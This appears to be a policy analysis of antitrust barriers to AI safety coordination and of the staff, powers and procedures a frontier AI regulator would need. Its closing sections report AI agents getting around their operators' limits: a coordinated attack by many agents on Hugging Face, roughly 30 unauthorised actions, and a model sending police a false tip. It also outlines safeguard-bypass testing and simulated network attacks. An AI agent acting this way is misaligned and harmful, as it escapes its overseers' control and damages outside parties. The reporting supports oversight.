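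Stanley Woodward, the associate attorney general now in charge of the antitrust division, has been more welcoming. He said on 17 September that any frontier developer with a concern "would get a meeting", but nobody had asked for one, according to Perfil's Spanish-language report *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported that by 7 October AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown. That is a much larger request than permission for certain conversations.

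On the same day, Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an exemption "a ruse" and proposed their own structure for safety talks, to use until "real leadership" arrives in Washington. Developers don't need an exemption just to talk if they can hold their talks lawfully. The analysis published by Mondaq advises them to define the subject narrowly, limit exchanges of commercially sensitive information, and let each company make its own decisions.

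Most of the experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce surveyed in November opposed an exemption but saw value in agency guidance. One recalled a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications".

Woodward said in September that the administration was considering updating the 2014 statement to cover AI, but neither agency appears to have published that guidance by early December. Nor do they appear to have replaced their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which the Biden administration withdrew in December 2024. The agencies began work on a replacement in February, according to Mondaq's *DOJ And FTC Seek Public Input For Guidance On Business Collaborations*. The old guidelines offered a "safety zone" to collaborations with no more than 20% of the market, which would have been of little help to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

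### The subscribers' lawsuit

The subscribers filed their lawsuit on 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay. They claim that the four companies reached an illegal agreement, largely through their leaders' public support for his proposal, and that slower progress makes a subscription worth less. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (Huamani, 2026) reported that the subscribers do not object to a company slowing down by itself.

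The case is still at an early stage. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the other defendants and take its part of the dispute to arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed, according to *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* (Koenig, 2026). On or shortly before 16 November, a judge refused to separate the company from the other defendants, according to *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026). We can't infer from the ruling whether the main claim is sound.

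The plaintiffs may struggle to prove that there was an agreement. Praising a rival's essay does not commit a company to following it, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all released new models in the following weeks. The plaintiffs will also have to show that they lost something. The Legal 500 describes a recent case in which consumers claimed that Google's search agreements had held back innovation. A federal judge dismissed the claims because the consumers had no evidence that better search engines would otherwise have existed.

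Public statements can still expose a company to antitrust accusations. In 2006 the FTC accused Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, of inviting a rival to collude, over its chief executive's remarks on a call with stock analysts. Executives who propose a joint slowdown in an essay run some risk of a similar accusation even if nobody accepts.

In November four non-profit groups sued the same companies, along with Meta, for nearly the opposite reason. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or releasing new models, according to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*. If a court ordered all five companies to stop, they could comply without agreeing with one another to do so.

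### Routes to legal cover

Miller (2026) argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. They could seek legal cover from the antitrust agencies, the president or Congress.

| Route | Who grants it | Protection | Could it cover a slowdown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy statement | Justice Department and FTC | Indicates when they are unlikely to sue | The 2014 statement does not |
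| Business-review letter | Justice Department | States its present intentions about one plan | Possibly, but it is unlikely to approve |
| Defense Production Act agreement | The president, with the attorney general's approval | A defence against federal and state antitrust claims | Possibly |
| Statute | Congress | Whatever Congress writes | Yes, if it says so |

Companies can request a business-review letter by describing a plan to the Justice Department before carrying it out. The department then says whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. In 2014 it cleared a platform for sharing information about cyber threats. A letter suits a well-defined project, such as a common incident database, but it does not bind private plaintiffs. The department can also change its position, which is a real concern because leadership of the antitrust division has changed more than once this year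 and Trump has nominated another new head.

Companies can also limit their antitrust liability by notifying the agencies of a joint research project under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. The act requires courts to judge such projects by the rule of reason, and it limits successful plaintiffs to their actual losses instead of three times as much. It does not protect an agreement to slow down unless that agreement counts as part of the research.

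The Defense Production Act, which Thomas suggests as a starting point, offers stronger protection from antitrust claims. The president must first find that there may be a direct threat to national defence, which the act defines broadly enough to include protecting critical infrastructure. Companies can then draw up a voluntary agreement with the government. The attorney general must consult the chairman of the FTC and find that no less anticompetitive arrangement could reasonably achieve the agreement's purpose. A federal official attends the meetings, and someone keeps a full transcript. A company that later faces an antitrust claim can defend itself by showing that it acted within the agreement. The government used this procedure in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic.

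An agreement on threat data or testing for cyber risks would fit these conditions fairly well. A general slowdown would fit them less well and would need the support of a president who wants the United States to stay ahead of China. European regulators would not have to accept it.

Only Congress can exempt developers from competition law. The agencies can promise not to sue, but they cannot stop a subscriber from suing, so a "waiver" from them would give only partial protection. In 2015, Congress passed a temporary law that exempted the sharing of certain cyber threat data. A similar law for AI could name the risks that developers may discuss, require an official to be present and expire after a few years. Some of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's experts prefer guidance because the agencies can change it more easily as the technology changes.

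### How far developers can go alone

Developers can agree on tests, check models and share warnings without anyone's permission if they are careful. They cannot safely agree to slow down without the state's permission, and an industry body would take a risk if it tried to keep a rival's model off the market. A regulator with the right powers could order each developer to wait. Leaving safety to the developers therefore works least well for slowing down, the task on which they most need to coordinate.

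Felstead argues that the possibility of antitrust action may deter companies from cooperating on safety, even if their fears are unfounded. This has happened in the insurance industry. In 2023 Munich Re left a climate alliance because of what it called material antitrust risks, and several other large insurers left soon afterwards, although no court had ruled against the alliance.

AI developers have been bolder. The members of the Frontier Model Forum announced their information-sharing agreement about three months after the government withdrew its guidelines, and OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models later that year. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on AI risks for several weeks, according to Perfil. Legal uncertainty evidently did not prevent this cooperation, but it may have discouraged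 talks about the pace of development, which the companies also have commercial reasons to avoid.

The financial risk need not be enormous. Suppose a jury found that an illegal slowdown had cost 20 million subscribers $1 a month each for six months. Their losses would be $120 million, which the court would triple to $360 million. The leading developers could afford that, but a longer delay or claims from business customers could make the figure much higher. The plaintiffs' lawyers would also get to read the companies' internal messages.

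Developers can legally lobby together for a law that would slow them all down. Since 1961 the Supreme Court has protected joint lobbying from antitrust claims, even for laws that would reduce competition. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could draft a law requiring a 60-day wait and campaign for it, but if they agreed to observe the wait before Congress passed the law, their customers could sue them.

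## What a regulator would need in order to coordinate

A law could make every developer wait 60 days before releasing a model, which rivals can't safely agree to do by themselves. It would achieve little if officials couldn't tell when a company had broken it. State capacity is a government's practical ability to do what its laws say, and for AI it consists mostly of things an outsider can check:

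- technical staff, and pay high enough to attract them
- computing power for running tests
- secure sites and security clearances
- access to unreleased models and internal records
- legal power to demand information and to stop a release
- steady funding
- rules that can change within weeks

### What each task demands

Every task needs competitive pay and steady funding. The other needs vary.

| Task | What it demands most | A practical check |
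|---|---|---|
| Agreeing tests and thresholds | Scientists who can design tests, and rules that change quickly | Can the agency replace an outdated test within weeks? |
| Checking models before release | Evaluators, computing power, cleared staff, and a right to see the model without its safeguards | Can testing start without the developer's consent? |
| Sharing news of incidents and threats | A legal duty to report, a secure channel, and staff on call | How many hours pass before rivals get a warning? |
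| Delaying together | Power to order a wait, and access to records of training and internal use | Would officials notice a developer that carried on in secret? |
| Penalising rule-breakers | Investigators, lawyers, and money for a long court case | Can the agency fine a developer more than it gained? |

Sharing warnings seems the easiest of these, but even that takes some organisation. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes a warning system for models that developers use only internally. A government coordinator would sort incoming reports by severity and pass each one to a standing group of experts on that kind of threat, such as hacking or the theft of a model. The groups would agree in advance on first steps, such as cutting a model off from a network. Developers' staff could take part, but not in cases involving their own company. Mehta points out that neither CAISI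 nor the Commerce Department's export-control bureau has a mandate to require such reports, so the system would have to start as a voluntary pilot.

### How many evaluators

Testing models takes more people. Suppose six developers each release four major models a year, and ten evaluators spend 21 working days on each model. The regulator then needs

6 × 4 × 10 × 21 = 5,040 staff-days a year.

If one person works 220 days a year, that comes to about 23 full-time evaluators. At Thomas's benchmark of $1 million each, their pay would be about $23 million. CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025), advertised for a CAISI research scientist at $120,579 to $195,200 a year. At the top of that range, 23 people would cost about $4.5 million.

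These assumptions are illustrative, and the answer grows in proportion to each. Four releases a year may be too few, since Google alone reportedly released four frontier models in about five weeks this autumn.

The regulator would also need more evaluators than the average in busy months. If all six developers submitted a model in the same month, it would need 60 evaluators to test them at once. With 23, it could form only two full teams, which could finish four of the six models in the 60 days that Josh Gottheimer's bill allows. The other two might go on sale unreviewed because, according to MeriTalk, the bill doesn't make developers wait if the government misses its deadline. The regulator could avoid this by using smaller teams, but they would test each model less thoroughly.

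The estimate covers only tests before release. METR has six employees inside Anthropic, and a regulator that wanted the same continuous presence at six developers would need another 36 people. It would also need about five people to keep one on duty day and night to receive incident reports. That brings the total to 64, not counting inspectors, lawyers, managers or anyone to test models that companies use only internally. The total also leaves out computing power, which could easily cost more than the staff.

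### Money, hiring rules or information

Money is probably the easiest shortage to fix. Sixty-four people at $1 million each would cost $64 million a year, about a twentieth of FINRA's budget. CAISI gets only $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published in June, would authorise $100 million a year for three years. An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to provide the money in its yearly budget. Later in June, a House committee advanced a separate Obernolte bill to put the centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

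Hiring rules are a harder problem. The U.S. Code's *Hiring Critical Technical Experts* lets NIST pay up to 15 specialists more than the normal scale allows, but only until August 2027. Their pay is capped at the vice president's official salary, a little under $300,000, which is less than a third of what Thomas thinks a good AI engineer costs. Fifteen people would also not fill the two testing teams. NIST already uses a shortened hiring process for some CAISI jobs because it has "a severe shortage of candidates".

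Besides pay, the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* lists slow hiring and divestment rules as obstacles to recruitment. Divestment rules can require officials to sell shares that conflict with their duties, and an engineer leaving OpenAI might have to give up far more in shares than in salary. Thomas notes that foreign nationals can't get the security clearances needed for sensitive cyber or biological tests, which shrinks the pool further. The institute adds that a shortage of computers approved for classified work delays or stops government AI projects. A regulator could therefore hire its evaluators and still have nowhere to run the most sensitive tests.

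However, a regulator doesn't have to match the developers' pay for everyone. Some people will accept less money to do work they think matters, and not every member of a testing team has to be a top engineer. Politicians from both parties also want to change the rules. In December 2025, Obernolte and Sara Jacobs backed the AI Talent Act to help agencies compete with private companies, which Jacobs said "can hire faster and pay more" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2025).

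A lack of information is worse, because extra staff can only partly make up for it. Companies currently grant access to their models at their own discretion, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article. To measure how much this matters, Mehta suggests multiplying each tester's hours by one weight for independence and another for access. The access weight is 1 for testers who can examine the whole model, 0.7 for those who can retrain it, 0.4 for those who can query it faster than ordinary users can, and 0.2 for those with only ordinary access.

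On those weights, 23 evaluators with ordinary access would count as fewer than five evaluators with full access, and the regulator would need about 115 with ordinary access to match 23 with full access. Mehta calls the weights placeholders, so the exact numbers mean little. But no number of evaluators asking questions from outside would find an unreported break-in recorded only in the developer's files.

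A regulator's most pressing need today is a legal right to information. Congress could create one with a single statute and fairly little money. After that, the lack of qualified people would probably matter most.

### How long a rule takes

A regulator also needs to change its rules as the models change. Hassabis expects an AI standards body to revise its tests perhaps every quarter, and Mehta would adjust requirements over periods of weeks to a few quarters. Federal agencies normally take much longer. As explained in GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026), an agency usually has to:

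1. publish the proposed rule and its legal basis
2. let the public comment
3. consider the comments and publish the final rule
4. wait at least 30 days before the rule takes effect, or 60 days for a major rule, so that Congress has time to reject it.

For the most economically significant rules, the agency must also give the White House an assessment of the costs, benefits and alternatives.

Estimates of how long rule-making takes vary widely. The 16 rules GAO studied in 2009 took about four years on average, ranging from about one year to nearly 14. Public Citizen, a group that favours stronger regulation, put the average at 2.4 years for economically significant rules and 3.8 years for those finished in 2016, according to Safety+Health's *Public Citizen*. The Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* argues that a few extreme cases have given rule-making a bad reputation. Among the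 rules it examined, the median time from first notice to final rule was 401 days, and 46% took less than a year.

The Cato figure leaves out the time an agency spends drafting before it publishes anything, which partly explains the gap. But even 401 days is slow for AI. The six developers would release about 26 models while the agency finished one rule, assuming each releases four a year.

The bills in Congress would require a regulator to move faster. Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require rules within 90 days of becoming law, according to Broadband Breakfast. The FRONTIER Act would allow 180 days for each of three sets of rules, but a newly created office would have to write them while still hiring its staff and might well miss the deadlines.

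Agencies have several ways to act more quickly.

| Procedure | How it saves time | Where it might suit AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interim final rule | The rule takes effect first and the public comments afterwards | A new danger that can't wait |
| Direct final rule | The rule takes effect on a set date unless someone objects | Minor corrections |
| Waiver by Congress | A statute excuses the agency from seeking comments first | Lists of tests and thresholds |
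| Emergency order | The agency acts against one model instead of writing a general rule | A model that may soon cause serious harm |

To issue an interim rule, an agency usually has to show "good cause", meaning that taking public comment first would be impracticable, unnecessary or against the public interest. Agencies rarely issue major rules this way. GAO counted 1,177 major rules between January 2013 and January 2025, and found only 116 interim rules that agencies had issued without first publishing a proposal. Many of those responded to the pandemic. A tight deadline from Congress can help, because agencies often cite deadlines as a reason for not taking comment first. Direct final rules would be little use for anything controversial, because the agency has to withdraw the rule if it receives an adverse comment, and a developer could easily submit one.

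The FRONTIER Act would let the regulator issue orders faster than it could make rules. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk, without waiting for the final order. The bill's general rules, however, would follow the ordinary procedure. Under the bill's text, the regulator could raise the computing power threshold at which the law applies to a model, but not lower it. If developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power, the law would not cover those models until Congress changed it. Even an increase in the threshold would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication.

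A regulator might avoid some of the delay by writing a short permanent rule that every frontier model must pass the agency's current tests, and then updating the tests separately. Agencies don't have to seek public comment on general statements of policy or on interpretations of existing rules. But a court could decide that a test capable of blocking a release is a rule whatever the agency calls it, so it would be safest for Congress to explicitly grant the power to update tests this way.

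### Special pay and industry fees

Thomas's case for a self-regulatory organisation (SRO) rests partly on his claim that Congress won't let civil servants earn $1 million and won't exempt chosen agencies from the normal rulemaking procedure.

He is right about the $1 million, but Congress has granted more of these freedoms than his argument suggests. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which collects bank fees and sets its own pay scales, is one of several examples. A 1989 law gave several financial regulators freedom over pay, and Congress extended it to the SEC in 2002, after the agency had lost staff to better-paid jobs. The U.S. Code's *Special hiring authority for scientific, engineering, and project management personnel* lets the Energy Department hire up to 60 specialists outside the civil-service laws, though with a lower limit on basic pay than NIST's.

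The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is perhaps the closest model for testing before release. Since 1992 it has charged drug companies fees to help pay for reviewing their products, and in return it has accepted target times for its decisions. It now aims to decide most standard applications within ten months of accepting them, and urgent ones within six. The fee for a full application is more than $4 million. An AI regulator could cover the pay of its 23 evaluators with a fee of slightly under $1 million per release, even at Thomas's salaries. (A regulator that depends on fees may become too friendly with the companies that pay them, which is a separate problem.)

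Congress has also made exceptions to the normal rule-making procedure. GAO notes that the pandemic relief law of 2020 required the Small Business Administration to issue rules for its emergency loans without prior notice. Another law lets the Energy Department use direct final rules for some energy and water standards, and 11 of the 12 major direct final rules in GAO's study came from that department. Both exceptions are narrow, and an exception for AI tests could be too if it covered only the list of tests and the scores that count as dangerous.

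Thomas's claim is about the combination of high pay, industry fees and fast rules, which no direct regulator seems to have received together. The June draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have given CAISI part of this combination. CAISI could have charged fees to large developers and spent the money without asking Congress each year. It could also have hired any number of experts outside the normal pay rules and paid them up to the vice president's salary. Opposition to the draft focused on other issues. Cybersecurity Dive reported complaints that it would override state laws and that regulation could harm innovation.

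But the draft never became law, and Trahan's summary of its successor, the FRONTIER Act, mentions neither fees nor special pay. The draft's section on CAISI would also have expired after three years, and few engineers would leave a secure, well-paid job for an office that might close then. The evidence suggests that American law could allow a well-equipped regulator, but gives no strong reason to expect one from this Congress or the next.

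### Powers first or staff first

Congress could build up a regulator's staff before giving it power over developers, or grant the power and expect the staff to follow. After holding expert workshops in 2023, Toner and Fist recommended starting with a modest power. Developers would have to register their most advanced models and tell the government how much computing power they had used, how the models performed in tests, and how they managed the risks. The office that ran the register could be a "seed crystal" around which more expertise would grow. They thought it was too early to require particular tests or licences, partly because agencies lacked the capacity and partly because nobody agreed on the tests. (Toner was then on OpenAI's board, and staff from OpenAI and Microsoft contributed to the workshops.)

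Their advice is partly out of date. CAISI has since completed more than 40 evaluations, and Congress is debating emergency powers that the advice did not cover. But a register would still be useful because it would give officials information they now lack and would take few people to run.

A regulator that can refuse products but has too few staff to review them can cause long delays, as the FDA did. Since 1938, companies have had to satisfy the agency that new drugs are safe, but it did not get the fees that paid for more reviewers until 1992. In the meantime, drugs waited in long queues, and by the late 1980s both manufacturers and patients were complaining.

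The harm an understaffed AI regulator might do depends on what the law says about missed deadlines. If models can go on sale when time runs out, as in Gottheimer's bill, a shortage of evaluators lets developers sell models without the compulsory review. If models must wait for approval, the same shortage delays harmless products and puts officials under pressure to approve models they haven't properly checked. The FAA approved the 737 MAX without fully understanding it, despite having had decades to build its expertise.

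Building the staff first has its own drawback, because they may be unable to act on what they learn. The June draft would have barred any government from regulating an activity on the basis of information that a company gave CAISI about it. That might have encouraged companies to be candid, much as secrecy does for the nuclear industry's institute. But if a developer had told CAISI that a model was dangerous, CAISI could not have based an order on that information. Ramzanali and Lenhart object that current proposals assume a public body with deep technical and legal capacity already exists, when none does.

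These problems affect some powers more than others. A duty to report incidents and open records to officials needs only a small staff, so Congress could impose it immediately. An emergency power to stop a model needs a few experts and lawyers who can act within hours, but the regulator should rarely have to use it. Approving every release requires dozens of evaluators, secure computers and tests that people trust. Congress could write that power into the same law and delay its start until the regulator had, say, tested two models at the same time and finished both within 30 days. That would also give developers a reason to support a larger budget, though those that wanted no regulator might prefer to keep the agency from meeting the standard.

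### Supervising an industry body

If an SRO ran the tests, the government would need fewer officials, but they would need the same range of skills. In Thomas's design, the supervising agency would approve the SRO's rules and budget, hear appeals, punish the SRO for neglecting its duties, veto unsuitable board members and write the rules for open-weight models. It would need CAISI's testing team to judge whether the SRO's tests were any good.

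On the same assumptions as before, an agency that repeated one in four of the SRO's evaluations would test six models a year. That would take 1,260 staff-days, or about six evaluators instead of 23. Six people wouldn't make up one full team, and the agency might want to repeat more than one test in a month when every developer released a model.

Those six would still need clearances, secure computers and a legal right to see the model, just as 23 would. The agency would also need lawyers to defend its decisions in court and someone with the authority to suspend a model at night or over a weekend. Steady funding might matter even more for this agency than for a direct regulator. If Congress cut its budget while the industry kept paying for the SRO, the SRO would keep testing, but nobody in government could check its work.

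## What governments can do today

The EU AI Office can fine frontier developers but has little public record of testing their models. UK AISI has no power to issue fines, though it has tested many of the leading models. CAISI is based in the United States, where most frontier developers have their headquarters, but has neither the Office's powers nor UK AISI's funding.

*NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives CAISI's budget. NIST, CAISI's parent body, gives the number of posts in its whole AI programme in its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*. The comparison between American and British staff comes from Transformer's July 2026 article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The other British and European staff and budget figures come from the governments themselves.

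| | CAISI | UK AISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Fewer than a third of UK AISI's (July 2026); NIST's whole AI programme had 93 posts (fiscal 2026) | More than 100 technical staff (2025) | More than 125 (2025) |
| Budget | $11.0 million (June 2026) | £66 million a year (2025) | €46.5 million to set it up (2024) |
| Power over developers | None (December 2026) | None (December 2026) | Can demand information, restrict or recall models, and fine (since 2 August 2026) |
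| Access to models | Voluntary agreements, often with safeguards reduced or removed (May 2026) | Voluntary agreements (2026) | A legal right to evaluate models (since 2 August 2026) |
| Output | More than 40 evaluations (by May 2026); ten practices for handling incidents (October 2026) | Evaluations, some of them public, and weaknesses that developers listed when they released new models (2026) | Code of practice (July 2025); no fine announced (by early December 2026) |

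Only some of the EU AI Office's staff oversee frontier models. Many others fund research or promote the use of AI, so counting all of its staff overstates its capacity for oversight.

### CAISI

Accounts of CAISI's budget differ slightly. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* gives $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years. Transformer gives about $15 million because it adds half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. The Associated Press puts CAISI's $10 million at about an eighth of UK AISI's budget, while Transformer says UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's $15 million. Both comparisons imply that UK AISI has roughly $80–90 million a year.

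The Trump administration has asked Congress to raise CAISI's budget by $17 million, to $28.0 million, in fiscal 2027. NIST's whole AI programme would grow by the same amount and gain 34 posts, so these are presumably meant for CAISI. They would fill three of the ten-person testing teams in the earlier estimate. Jay Obernolte's bill to put CAISI into law would provide $20 million a year, although he told a hearing in July that CAISI would eventually need closer to $100 million. FedScoop reports that he proposed the larger sum and then withdrew it because nobody could yet say exactly what CAISI would need. Transformer gives a different reason, a House rule that capped the bill at $20 million.

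Transformer reports that CAISI is widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning models. But it has struggled to keep a director. The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took the job in April. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in.

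Outsiders can no longer judge most of CAISI's work. In May the Commerce Department took down a web page describing CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models, according to Transformer. The halt may not have been complete, because NIST's website carries a CAISI assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June. NIST also lists an April evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese model. The public can learn something about foreign models from such reports, but American developers can't use them to judge whether their domestic rivals are being careful.

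CAISI's official mission also includes two goals that can conflict. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* assigns it to test American models for dangers to national security and to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". An agency that wants to keep foreign governments from regulating American models may be reluctant to tell them what is wrong with those models.

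CAISI leads only unclassified evaluations. Under the June executive order, the NSA sets the classified standard for dangerous hacking ability and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside the process can catch the NSA's mistakes. It suggests bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and don't depend on money from developers.

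### UK AISI

UK AISI also depends on developers' consent, but it seems to have achieved more than CAISI. According to Transformer, OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. The documentation includes only what the developers chose to publish, and CAISI may have reported weaknesses privately or found them in classified work.

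The institute tests both what a model could do if misused and how easily someone could get round its safeguards. To measure hacking ability, for example, evaluators can test how far a model gets in attacking a practice network. In April 2026, UK AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview sometimes completed a simulated attack on a company's network that no earlier model had finished. No staff were defending the practice network, so the result doesn't show that the model could break into a well-protected company. But it gave ministers and banks an early, independent sign of how quickly the danger was growing.

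To test a model's safeguards, evaluators look for prompts or other tricks that make it give help it should refuse, then tell the developer what worked. The developer can fix the weakness before release or launch the model without fixing it.

UK AISI has better connections in government than CAISI does. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. In September 2025 it took on an interim director who had been a chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals-intelligence agency. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre and passes its findings to existing regulators. So people who run other parts of the government listen to UK AISI, even though no British law requires developers to do so.

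Britain has few frontier developers, so it could not easily have become the main regulator of OpenAI or Anthropic. A developer that disliked a compulsory British test could release its model elsewhere first. A medium-sized country may gain more influence by offering useful expertise than by having the power to block releases.

### The EU AI Office and the Code of Practice

The European Union did give its office legal power. The EU AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them through the EU AI Office since 2 August 2026. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. The developer must assess and reduce the model's most serious risks, protect it from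 theft, and report serious incidents.

The Act states these duties in only a few lines, and the Code of Practice supplies the detail. People sometimes describe the Code as the industry's own work, but independent experts drafted it after taking comments from developers and many others. Zhang and colleagues explain how it fits with the law:

1. The Act sets binding duties for every developer whose model poses a systemic risk.
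2. A developer can choose whether to sign the Code.
3. If it signs, it can use the Code to show that it complies with the Act.
4. If it doesn't sign, it still has to comply, and has to show this in some other way.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta is still bound by the AI Act, but it now has to prove that its own methods are good enough.

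Under the Code, each developer writes a safety framework covering four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of control; serious cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The developer sorts models into tiers by capability, and at least one tier must describe capabilities that no current model has. It also estimates when it might build a model that exceeds its highest tier, so that officials can prepare. The developer runs smaller evaluations at set points in development. If an incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, the developer must report it within two days, and reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing.

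This is a form of supervised self-regulation without an industry body. Developers choose their own thresholds, which may still differ, but a public office can question their choices.

The Office has much broader powers than any other body in the table. If it learned that a model on sale in Europe had scored alarmingly high on a test of biological knowledge, it could demand the developer's records, evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so, and then require better safeguards. If necessary, the Commission could restrict the model or have it withdrawn. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with €20 billion in turnover, that is €600 million, which could exceed what it would gain by neglecting safety.

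In the four months since August, the Office does not appear to have announced a fine, a restriction or a finding against any frontier developer. This isn't necessarily a failure, because the Commission must hear a company's side before penalising it, models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, and officials may be asking questions in private. But the Office has not yet shown that it can use its powers against a company that resists. It also relies partly on outside help. In 2025 the Commission offered about €9 million for contractors to help assess dangerous capabilities.

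The law is also tied to the European market. The Office could keep a model out of Europe, but it could not stop an American developer from releasing the same model in the United States. Its power over a model that a company uses only internally is less certain.

### The interventions of June 2026

The United States had no comparable law in June 2026, but it restricted a frontier developer sooner than the Europeans. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed his order on voluntary reviews, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and those who worked for Anthropic. In response, Anthropic turned off the models for every customer, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. It presumably could not tell quickly enough which users were foreign.

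Anthropic said the government believed it had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. Anthropic replied that the weakness was narrow and that models already on the market carried the same risk. If that was true, the order removed one company's product while other models with the same risk stayed on sale.

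CAISI seems to have tested the model only days before the order. Its head, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on the model's abilities and held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday. But Transformer describes the decision as resulting from a struggle for influence among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, in which CAISI's evaluations had little effect. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access, while another White House official pushed for terms the industry would prefer.

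The White House also reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released after a delay. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that informal negotiations ended both restrictions within weeks.

The government took Anthropic's models off the market within days of testing them, far sooner than it could have written an ordinary rule. It could act this quickly because it used a law written for exports, which let it restrict one company without first setting a general standard. But the restriction was a poor tool for coordination because it applied only to Anthropic, and its rivals could go on selling.

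The government had expertise, at least within CAISI, but no procedure required decision-makers to use it. A larger budget would not fix this, because decision-makers could still leave CAISI out of the discussion. Congress could require the Commerce Secretary to obtain and publish a technical finding before restricting a model. The FRONTIER Act would partly do this by calling for a written finding.

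The interventions did worst on predictability. Neither developer could have looked up which test result would stop a release, or what it had to do to get the restriction lifted. Foreign governments couldn't predict the interventions either. Several allies were already using Mythos to look for weaknesses in their critical systems. Just Security notes that they lost access a week after Trump directed agencies to ensure that no company could switch off an AI system that American forces depend on. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, wrote that a country relying on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight".

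A defender of the administration could say that an unfamiliar danger calls for improvisation, and that officials did correct themselves within weeks. That is a reasonable excuse for the first intervention. It would be a weaker one next time, particularly while the framework that the administration finished in August remains secret. (Whether officials favoured some companies over others is a separate question.)

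### Guidance on incidents

In October, NIST's CAISI, the NSA and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which addresses a problem that had become urgent over the summer. It sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents. It defines a "control incident" as an agent taking significant actions, without instruction, that get around its operator's limits, and a near-miss as an event that could easily have become a control incident.

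Much of the advice is practical. Developers should give agents only the access they need, let them communicate with each other only through intended channels, and limit them to approved parts of the internet. Developers should also expect agents to find and exploit mistakes in the setup. After an incident, they should check that containment works before restarting, coordinate with anyone affected, notify the government, and share information publicly. The July attack on Hugging Face, in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together, would have been harder to carry out if OpenAI had fully followed this advice.

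A small technical agency can do this kind of work well. The definition also covers incidents in training and testing, which Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act leaves out. But a company that ignores the advice faces no penalty. In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still listed sharing information about incidents as an area for future work.

In TechRadar's opinion article *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a security company executive objects that the guidance addresses developers and neglects the organisations their agents break into. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party. Other incidents, like the Medicare breach, came to light slowly. Google took about four months to confirm a breach from May, and Anthropic said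 it took 72 days to notice that one of its models had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. The executive has a commercial interest in the subject, but delays this long suggest that voluntary reporting needs a deadline.

### The American states

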